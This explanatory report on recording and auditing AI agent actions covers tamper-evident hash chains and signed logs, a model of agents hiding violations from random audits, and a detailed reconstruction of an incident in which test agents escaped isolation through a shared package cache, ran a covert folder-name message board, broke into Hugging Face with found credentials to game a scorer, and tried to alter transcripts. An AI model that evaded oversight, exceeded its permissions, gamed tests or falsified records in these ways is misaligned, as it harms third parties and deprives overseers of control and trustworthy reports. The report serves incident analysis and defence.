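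Larger models alone didn't reliably solve the problem in FALAT's tests, though models released since may do better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, from October 2026, still describes model judges as potentially unreliable on long runs. Human review is also difficult, because tracing hundreds of steps by hand takes a lot of work and different readers reach different conclusions.

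Some methods give the judge less to work out. AgentRx, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* also describes, has a model write conditions that a correct run should meet, checks every step against them, and passes the results to the judge. For the refund run, one condition might be that after a refusal, the agent makes no payment without approval. The check would then flag the first payment of 90 euros. This works only if the model writes the right condition. Coding agents' failures are harder to trace because their transcripts contain long stretches of code unrelated to the failure. A newer benchmark, RootSE, covers these runs.

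In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model read the finished transcript of an agent's run and tested whether the model's activations for each step distinguish the root cause from the other steps. They found only limited separation, and then trained a program to extract a clearer signal. The result doesn't show whether the acting agent's own activations would reveal more.

These benchmarks don't use the most complete records possible. The formal definition treats each step as an agent's output, so a transcript may lack the exact context, the retrieved documents and the discarded instructions. More complete records might raise the scores, but we can't tell from these benchmarks by how much.

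The labels are also partly a matter of convention. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure. If an agent repeated an unsuccessful search, they marked each repetition but not the first attempt. They discussed unclear cases, such as whether to blame the agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool result, until they agreed. These rules are sensible, but other annotators could have chosen different ones. A program that follows different rules will score badly even if its explanation is useful.

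A developer can also rerun the agent from the checkpoint before a suspected step, with that step corrected, and see whether the run now succeeds. Several different corrections may work, though. The refund agent might have behaved properly if the help page had been up to date, if the refusal had included an instruction to ask a person, or if the payment tool had added up payments for the same order. Under a benchmark that counts only the agents' own steps, the mistake would probably be the first payment of 90 euros, but the shop might prevent more trouble by fixing the help page or the payment tool.

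## Protecting the record from alteration

An investigator who uses debugging tools or reruns assumes that the transcript is genuine. After a real incident, someone may have had a reason and an opportunity to change it, so the investigator first has to ask who could have edited it unnoticed.

An agent can alter the record if it has write access to where the framework keeps it, for example a log file in the folder where a coding agent runs commands. According to Digi24's *Raport alarmant*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or falsify their activity history in internal tests. The framework can also change the record in normal operation, as the smolagents callback does when it clears old screenshots.

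The company that runs the agent, called the operator, usually controls the servers, the database and the backups. In a dispute over the refund, the shop would be both a party and the keeper of the log. It can limit the agent's permissions and fix the framework's code, but it can't protect the log from its own changes without involving someone else. Since somebody can nearly always change a record, engineers mostly try to make it tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect a later change.

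### Three places to record a tool call

A company can record a tool call inside the agent's own environment, at the point where the framework executes the call, or at the outside service that receives it.

| Where | What a recorder there can capture | What it misses | Who can usually change the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment | The commands, programs and file changes that one tool call sets off | Calls that the framework refused, and approvals | The agent and the operator |
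| The framework's execution point | Each request with its arguments, the decision to allow or refuse it, any approval, and the result | Steps inside a script that one call starts, and actions that don't go through the framework | The operator, and the agent if it has access to the framework's process |
| The outside service | The request as it arrived, and what the service did | Refused calls, the user's instructions, and calls to other services | The service |

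In the refund run, the payment service would have a record of the two 90-euro payments, but not of the refused request for 180 euros, which never left the shop. The framework's log could include all three. If the agent had run a script that contacted the payment service directly, the framework's log might show only that a script ran, while the payment service would still have a record of every payment.

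A team that can build only one recorder should probably put it at the framework's execution point, because refusals and approvals happen there and the payment service already keeps its own records. The recorder should run as a separate process that the agent has no permission to change.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It proposes combining records from the user's software, the agent and the outside service, each of which logs its own part of an interaction. Shared identifiers travel with the requests, so an auditor can connect a customer's instruction to a tool call and then to a payment. Each record also refers to the event that led to it, which should help an auditor distinguish two payments of the same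 amount.

They argue that an agent's record of itself can be useful but can't settle a dispute with a third party. The service's record should therefore describe the request as the service received it, not as the agent reported it. The proposal doesn't help if a service refuses to keep records or if one operator controls every role.

### How to make a change detectable

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which has no command for editing or deleting old entries. This prevents accidental changes and stops an agent with ordinary permissions from altering entries. But an administrator who can replace the underlying files can still change an entry, and a reader would have no way to tell.

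A hash chain makes many such changes visible. For each new entry e(t), the program computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), e(t))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fingerprint of fixed length. Because each hash depends on the one before it, a change to an early entry affects every later hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small Python library that works this way. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. To check a log, the library recomputes the chain from the start and reports the position of the first mismatch.

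The program has to turn an entry into the same bytes each time, or an unchanged entry will fail the check. JSON, a common log format, allows different ways of writing the same number and ordering the same fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for recording agents' actions, therefore uses a stricter format.

SHA-256 hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the entry's amount and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. Someone later changes the second entry from 90 to 50.

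| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refused request | 180 | 217 | 180 | 217 |
| 2. Payment | 90 | 119 | 50 | 079 |
| 3. Payment | 90 | 493 | 90 | 013 |

If the log still contains the original hashes, the auditor's program computes 079 for entry 2, finds 119 in the log and reports a mismatch. Replacing 119 with 079 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, where the program computes 013 and finds 493. But if the same person also replaces 493 with 013, the whole chain is consistent again and the check succeeds.

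Another weakness of the toy function is that two inputs with the same hash are easy to find. For example, a payment of 1,090 euros in entry 2 would also produce 119. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

A chain alone doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. One remedy is for the recorder to digitally sign each hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the private key can compute the hashes 079 and 013 but can't sign them. Signing protects the log from the agent as long as the agent can't use the key, but it doesn't protect the log from an operator who can use the key to sign a new version.

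The other remedy is to give the latest hash to someone else. If the shop's accountant has 493 on file, an auditor who computes 013 will know that the log has changed. The accountant needs only the hash, so the shop doesn't have to hand over its customers' data. However, entries written after the last hash was sent aren't protected. If the shop sends the hash every evening, someone could rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon.

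Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten this gap by grouping events into batches and publishing a hash for each batch on a public blockchain. With one event per second and 100 events per batch, the gap is about 100 seconds. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices, so the real cost could differ considerably.

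Most companies can protect their records from alteration without a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log, an append-only register that outsiders can check. The researchers recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

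They also tested which changes each layer detects, using a log of 10,000 events and ten positions for each kind of change:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with batch hashes | Chain with published batch hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different people different versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

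The chain missed changes to the last entry because each entry in this design contains the hash of the previous entry but not its own, so no entry yet contained the last one's hash. Outside copies matter, as the last row shows, because an operator could keep two versions of a log, each with a valid chain, and only a hash published earlier would show which version came first.

The percentages are not very conclusive, since 100% means ten out of ten. The tampering program evidently did not recompute the later hashes, because a fully recomputed chain would have passed the check. The results in the second column would be much worse if someone rewrote the whole log.

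### What a valid chain can't show

A valid chain protects only the entries that the framework wrote, so it can't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder can number only the events it receives.

They suggest that special hardware could eventually help by proving to an outsider which program is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't replaced or disabled the recorder. This is future work, and the hardware could still have weaknesses.

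A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the framework wrote it. If the framework wrongly records that a manager approved a payment, the chain protects the false entry just as it would a true one. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, an auditor can trust only the entries from before the takeover. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the record of an approval include the approver's signature for the specific action, which is harder to fake than a name in a text field.

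A chain also doesn't reveal that its last entries are missing. If someone deletes entry 3 from the example, the remaining hashes, 217 and 119, are still correct. To detect the deletion, the auditor must know from another source how the log ended, such as the accountant's copy of 493. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but for truncation this holds only when the auditor has such a source.

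The same problem arises when an agent stops the process that records its session, as happened in the test run described earlier. Every surviving entry would pass the check. But if an outsider expects a new hash every few minutes, a long gap is a reason to investigate. Someone has to watch for such gaps, though, and an operator could delay the copies deliberately.

An outside hash can't restore lost content. If the shop deletes the whole log, the accountant can prove that a log existed but not what it contained.

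### Integrity levels and their cost

*Auditable Agents* measures protection on a scale with four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing. Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries through the normal interface |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A changed entry no longer matches the later hashes |
| 3 | Signed | A third party can check who signed the entries without relying on the original system |

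The scale is useful for describing a framework, but it has no level for copies held by outsiders. A company that signs its own log reaches level 3, yet it could rewrite the log and sign it again. If the company is dishonest, a level 2 log whose latest hash is held by an outside accountant may be better evidence than a level 3 log that never leaves the company. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the signing key as well as what level the log reaches.

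Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Speed is unlikely to be the reason, since their own tool, Aegis, produces signed and hash-chained records, which puts it at level 3, and adds little delay. Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans its arguments for risks, checks it against company policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A run with 100 tool calls would therefore take less than a second longer.

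The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole interception, including the scan, the policy check and a network request, so they don't show how long signing takes by itself. In the tests, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which suggests that the checks may cause more trouble than the delay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured recording more directly. On artificial workloads, their full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. An ordinary log without any protection took about 20 microseconds in the same test, so the increase was about 27, although they describe the full 48 as added time. Storage per event rose from 272 to 512 bytes, mostly because the entries have more fields. Every hundredth event took up to around 30 milliseconds because the system had to close a batch and sign it for publication. A framework can close and sign batches in the background.

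They also replayed a small sample of 38 events from real coding agents, which took even less time per event.

### Three designs compared

Agent Flight Recorder, the library by Ojewale and colleagues, and the IETF draft all aim at trustworthy records, but they record different things.

| | Agent Flight Recorder | Ojewale and colleagues | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the record | Each action of an agent | Changes to a model and its deployment, with the approvals | Interactions between users, agents and services |
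| Who records | A program that intercepts tool calls | The developers' tools, and people who enter decisions | Each party records its own part |
| Main protection | Hash chain with published batch hashes | Hash chain, with signatures and outside copies as options | Signed records, optionally in a transparency log |
| Stage | Prototype with measurements | Proof of concept | Proposal |

Agent Flight Recorder would help most with the refund itself. Each entry has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the policy decision, any human approval, what the framework executed, and what changed. Other fields identify the documents the agent had retrieved, the software version, and, where one agent delegated to another, who asked for the action. An auditor could find the refused request, see that the later payments had no approval, and check the retrieved help page against its hash.

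Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test with a planted failure, a text search for the policy check behind a destructive command returned 79 results, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose both the failure and the questions, and plain text search is a weak baseline, so a company with a good search tool would probably gain less.

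The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its form varies between providers, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that some contracts may forbid storing it. These objections are reasonable, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent split the payment would need a separate transcript.

The chain covers short records, each containing a hash of an event's full content. The recorder encrypts the content itself and stores it elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. The chain also remains valid if the operator later has to erase a customer's data.

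Ojewale and colleagues address events that may happen months before a run. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had, who approved the release, and whether anyone had changed the system in an emergency. Their library lets managers record approvals and exceptions in the same chain as the technical events. In the refund case, such a log could show who had raised the limit on payments that need no approval, but it might contain neither of the two payments. They also caution that the order of events doesn't prove that one caused another.

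The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz is the only one of the three that gives the payment service a recording role of its own. It also separates two kinds of assurance. Attestation provides evidence about the software that produced a record and how that software was configured. Registration in a transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time and that everyone sees the same version. Neither proves that the record is true. The draft isn't an adopted standard, and it expires on 19 November 2026 unless Kuehlewind and Birkholz replace it. A shop could use it to decide what to ask of a payment service, but can't yet expect the service to support it.

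### Audits of an agent that can hide evidence

How well a record is protected may also affect what the agent does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this with an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it chooses the unauthorised one, how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider commits in advance to auditing runs at random and sets the penalty in the agent's training objective. The agent knows the odds and chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff.

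In a simplified version, the payoff from a violation is:

payoff = g − k − a × d × S

Here g is the gain from the violation, k is the cost of hiding it, a is the probability of an audit, d is the probability that an audit finds the evidence, and S is the penalty. The agent violates the rule if the payoff is positive.

Take an invented case with a penalty of 100. An agent that hides nothing has no hiding cost, and every audit finds the violation. Hiding costs 4 and lowers the chance that an audit finds the evidence to 20%. Two agents differ only in what they gain:

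| Gain from the violation | Audits of 4% of runs | Audits of 8% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Violates openly | Follows the rules |
| 10 | Violates openly, with a 4% chance of detection | Violates and hides it, with a 1.6% chance of detection |

More frequent audits deter the agent with less to gain from breaking the rules. The other agent keeps breaking them but now finds it worthwhile to hide its violations, so the provider is less likely to catch it than before. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing can have both effects at once. They also show that an agent that keeps violating the rules may do more harm to third parties as auditing increases.

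To deter the second agent in this example, the provider would have to audit more than 30% of runs or raise the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing just over 3% would be enough. The provider has more room to raise penalties for agents than for human employees, whose wealth limits the fines they can pay.

However, no penalty deters the agent if it can erase all the evidence and lose less by doing so than it gains from the violation. Then d is zero, and so is the expected penalty, however large S is. In the example, the agent's payoff would always be 6. The provider would have to make hiding the evidence harder or the violation less rewarding, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops when it can't complete a task legitimately.

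A better-protected log changes d. If hiding the evidence still left an 80% chance of finding it, auditing just over 10% of runs would deter both agents at the original penalty. The agent also must not be able to learn in advance which runs the provider will audit. If it can find out with some effort, the provider can't keep making audits rarer by raising the penalty.

The working paper is theoretical, doesn't measure how real agents behave, and hasn't been peer reviewed. It assumes an agent that responds to penalties as a calculating person would, but a trained model may not. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that hiding may cost an agent nothing if it uses the provider's computers to do it.

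Even so, the model is a reason for providers to interpret their own audit statistics carefully. If the shop doubles its audits and finds fewer violations per audit, its agents may be behaving better or hiding more violations. The shop could find out which by comparing its log with the payment service's records for a random sample of refunds, including those that no audit had flagged.

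## Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In August 2026, outside investigators had to compare records in this way on a much larger scale. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the investigators wanted to know what the agents had done, how they had worked together and why. One of their most useful sources was a software package cache, which nobody had intended as a record.

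### The attack

In early July, OpenAI ran tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. But the agents shared Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages. Some of them discovered that they could create folders there and write messages in the folder names, which they came to use as a message board. They also reached the internet through Artifactory.

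Many of the agents on the board probably had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests. They used login credentials they had found online. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

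In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

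### Three sets of records

| Record | Who held it | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI | The agents' actions and raw reasoning | Times for individual actions, and some periods of activity |
| The message board | OpenAI, in the package cache | Messages and files that the agents shared | Reliable names, and anything the agents did not post |
| About 17,600 recovered actions | Hugging Face | What the attackers did or tried to do | The reasoning, and a way to tell the agents apart |

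Hugging Face began with the least information, because the agents ran on another company's computers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face rebuilt from logs the attackers had left on a code sandbox. The agents had taken over this sandbox, a rented environment belonging to someone else, and used it as a base. The recovered actions begin early on July 9, two days before the first breach of Hugging Face itself. Activity was uneven, with 1,135 actions on July 10 and 7,677 on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

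*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. A log of only successful actions would therefore have contained less than half of what Hugging Face found, and its staff would have learned little from it about which weaknesses the attackers had tried.

Hugging Face's record was much weaker evidence of who had acted. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the timeline's description of the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". OpenAI's records show hundreds of agents, which divided up the work and assigned each other tasks. If many agents share stolen credentials and send their requests through the same sandbox, the receiving service probably can't distinguish them from a single attacker.

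The transcripts and the message board came from OpenAI. Its July 20 copy of the relevant part of the package cache contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names starting with "zz", which the agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments, because the agents could share a file only by splitting it across hundreds or thousands of folder names. Wijk and colleagues put the fragments together and found about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and some entries they couldn't classify, for a total of over 70,000. They also examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

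### Matching messages to transcripts

An agent that posted a message had to make a tool call to do so. The message should therefore appear twice, once on the board and once in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Wijk and colleagues used this to estimate how much of the agents' activity they had:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between July 7 and July 13, leaving out file fragments.
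2. For each message, an AI analyst searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written it.
3. If the analyst couldn't find the call, it looked for an agent whose name and work fitted the message.

The analyst found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent but not the tool call, and for one it found neither. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

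With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence intervals for these estimates are about 86% to 97% for the actions and about 95% to almost 100% for the agents.

An earlier round of the same test had found a much larger gap. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI estimated that the selected set contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

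OpenAI then ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board's location, and found 1,196. The first set may well have looked complete, since it contained every stage of the attack. The investigators could measure what was missing only because they had a second record that OpenAI hadn't selected in the same way.

Matching also helped establish which agent had written each message. Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one announced that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429. The investigators had to trace the rest back to transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to one agent. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others, but before the investigators had the larger set, they had thought it was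 a stage in one of the agents' projects.

The 90% figure applies only to activity on this message board. The investigators sampled messages from the board, and OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts because they mentioned the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records, and the test wouldn't reveal the omission. Agents also communicated in other parts of the package service and on outside sites. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in the package service. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but did not check it carefully.

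### Estimating when things happened

The transcripts included approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. Without them, it was hard to establish which agent had discovered something first and which had copied it.

Wijk and colleagues worked around the problem by looking for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in the date of a web response. Between two such moments, they assumed that each entry in the transcript took equally long:

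t(k) = t₀ + (k/n) × (t₁ − t₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps since t₀. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:30 at entry 100, the formula puts entry 60 at 10:10. But if a single tool call after entry 60 took 25 of the 30 minutes, entry 60 happened at about 10:02.

The method was tested by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy.

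OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls. For ten of them, the agent had seen the time, and those times were accurate to within a few seconds. The times for the other ten were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if a quarter of all the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

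OpenAI's own report gives times to the minute, so the two accounts can be compared:

| Event (times in UTC) | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials, July 10 | Around 9:40 | 9:41 |
| An agent first obtains files from a Hugging Face server, July 11 | Around 4:40 | 4:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, July 11 | Around 16:00 | 16:07 |
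| The message board begins, July 8 | 23:00 | 16:01 |

The first three accounts agree closely, but they aren't fully independent because Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details. The accounts differ on what the agent found on July 10, with Wijk and colleagues mentioning two working credentials and OpenAI listing 14.

The seven-hour difference over when the message board started may come from what each side counted as a message. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board began by creating folders to see what was possible, and wrote to other agents only about seven hours later. The entry at 16:01 may have been one of those tests. A server log shows that an agent created a folder, but an auditor needs the transcript to tell whether the agent wanted anyone to read the folder's name.

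### Resets and altered entries

The agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier point and removed the recent part of its transcript. The agent's posts on the board remained. One agent found its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. An investigator with only that agent's transcript would have found no sign of the messages either.

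Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. An unknown number of transcripts also end too early. In one case, a message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after the last entry in its author's transcript.

Losing the agent's memory in a reset is a technical problem, but OpenAI's system didn't have to lose the transcript too. If it had kept the later turns in its log, as L3M does when it rewinds an agent, the investigators could have read them even though the agent no longer had them in memory.

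Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that did not match what had run. But OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two reports may refer to different logs or different kinds of change, and neither explains the discrepancy. The cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

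Agents could also have altered the message board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. However, by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the package service, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. Wijk and colleagues think a significant change is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one. A hash of the board held by an outsider would have been better evidence than this argument about motive.

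### Delegating the reading to AI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had contained only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. For each of twelve questions, such as whether an agent had tried to deceive people, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then examined the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators checked a few passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free.

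The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine. A person could check those ten, but the model had passed over thousands of other entries, too many to check by hand for missed cases.

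The model's analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the action.

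GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to share its transcripts with a competitor.

Hugging Face also used AI analysts, which worked through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security company Elastic reports that models hosted by other companies refused to process the material, so Hugging Face had to run its own. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at first, because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking also blocked the study of hacking. OpenAI could switch these safeguards off for them. A smaller company investigating an attack may have nobody to ask for this, so it should find out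 before an attack which model it can use.

### What the reasoning added

Hugging Face concluded from its records that the agent attacked it to cheat on the test, expecting to find solutions there. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but think most were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

The investigators base this on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. An AI analyst found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

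Hugging Face could hardly have told from its own log whether the agents wanted solutions or wanted to understand the scorer, because an agent would download a private dataset in the same way for either purpose. The difference matters to OpenAI because, if the agents had only wanted solutions, it could have removed the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. An agent that wants to understand the scorer has a reason to break into any system that might contain a clue.

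The transcripts alone could also have misled the investigators. The agents had worked out early how to compute the answers to their tasks, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers computed this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. The investigators needed to know how OpenAI had configured the test to see that much of the agents' effort, including the attack, was based on a false belief.

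Nobody could test the explanation by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that investigators had to rely on what the agents had written about their motives.

### Alerts before and after the attack

OpenAI had evidence of similar behaviour two weeks before the breach. Its technical report describes three alerts:

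| Date | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | ExploitGym agents were scanning the internal network and using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, signs that agents had gained administrator access to the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
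| July 19 | Unusual requests from accounts connected with the package service | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

The responders on June 27 identified both the test and the message board. Yet according to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance when they dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI already had the information, so better logs would not have solved this problem. It needed a rule about who had to receive the information and when a test had to stop.

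For nine days after the first breach, OpenAI also didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Each company had records that pointed to the other, but neither could identify the attacker until they compared them.

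OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, it comes from OpenAI's own review after the fact, and the report doesn't include figures on false alarms.

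Hugging Face has made a similar change, so a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion's two busiest days were a Saturday and a Sunday.

OpenAI's plan also includes sensors on individual machines, a common standard for monitoring its research systems, and tools for stopping a test quickly. These should help OpenAI notice the next incident. The plan doesn't include commitments to record the time of each action, keep transcripts intact through resets, or preserve logs for a set period, all of which would help investigators.

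### Logs and state in this case

The message board was closer to saved state than to a log. It was a directory of folders in a cache, and it preserved a history only because the agents kept adding folders and, as far as anyone knows, didn't remove any. An earlier board on the same service didn't carry over when OpenAI switched to a fresh installation with an empty cache on July 6. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, so the messages may still exist, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch.

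Other leftover state was also useful, since the credentials that connected the two companies' investigations were in stored files, not in an action log. But state was poor evidence of what the agents had done at Hugging Face. On July 13, they proposed a change to a private code repository and used it to run a program there. Someone later closed the proposal and deleted the branch, so the finished code contains no trace of it.

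The transcripts were the best single record for reconstructing the attack because they contained attempts, results and reasons together. Their main weaknesses were avoidable. For example, the framework could have recorded a time with each entry using only a few bytes. Recovering the times later took days of work, and some estimates were still hours off.

The case is less informative about how investigations usually go. OpenAI cooperated, shared raw reasoning that it normally keeps private, and let the investigators use its models for free, though they took no payment for their work. It also excluded from the investigation the agents' attack on its own systems after July 13 and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, this left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge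 taking care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The reconstruction was also easier because the agents coordinated in writing, which left a second record of their work. A single agent in a shop or a bank would have no reason to produce one. One case also can't show how often an agent's records are good enough. This one came to light because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI still had the files. Investigators would probably never hear of an incident that the target didn't notice and whose files the developer hadn't kept.

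## What to keep, for how long, and what the law requires

OpenAI still had its agents' transcripts when the investigators arrived in August 2026. Many companies delete such records early to save money or protect their customers. But a company can't know during a run whether an investigator will later ask about it, so it has to decide in advance what to keep.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping nearly everything at first, including both events and state. Developers and deployers (the companies that put agents to use) would by default store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter that screens messages. Each entry would include a time, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the name of the model or component. Developers and deployers would also keep a history of changes to the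 system and a record of each tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

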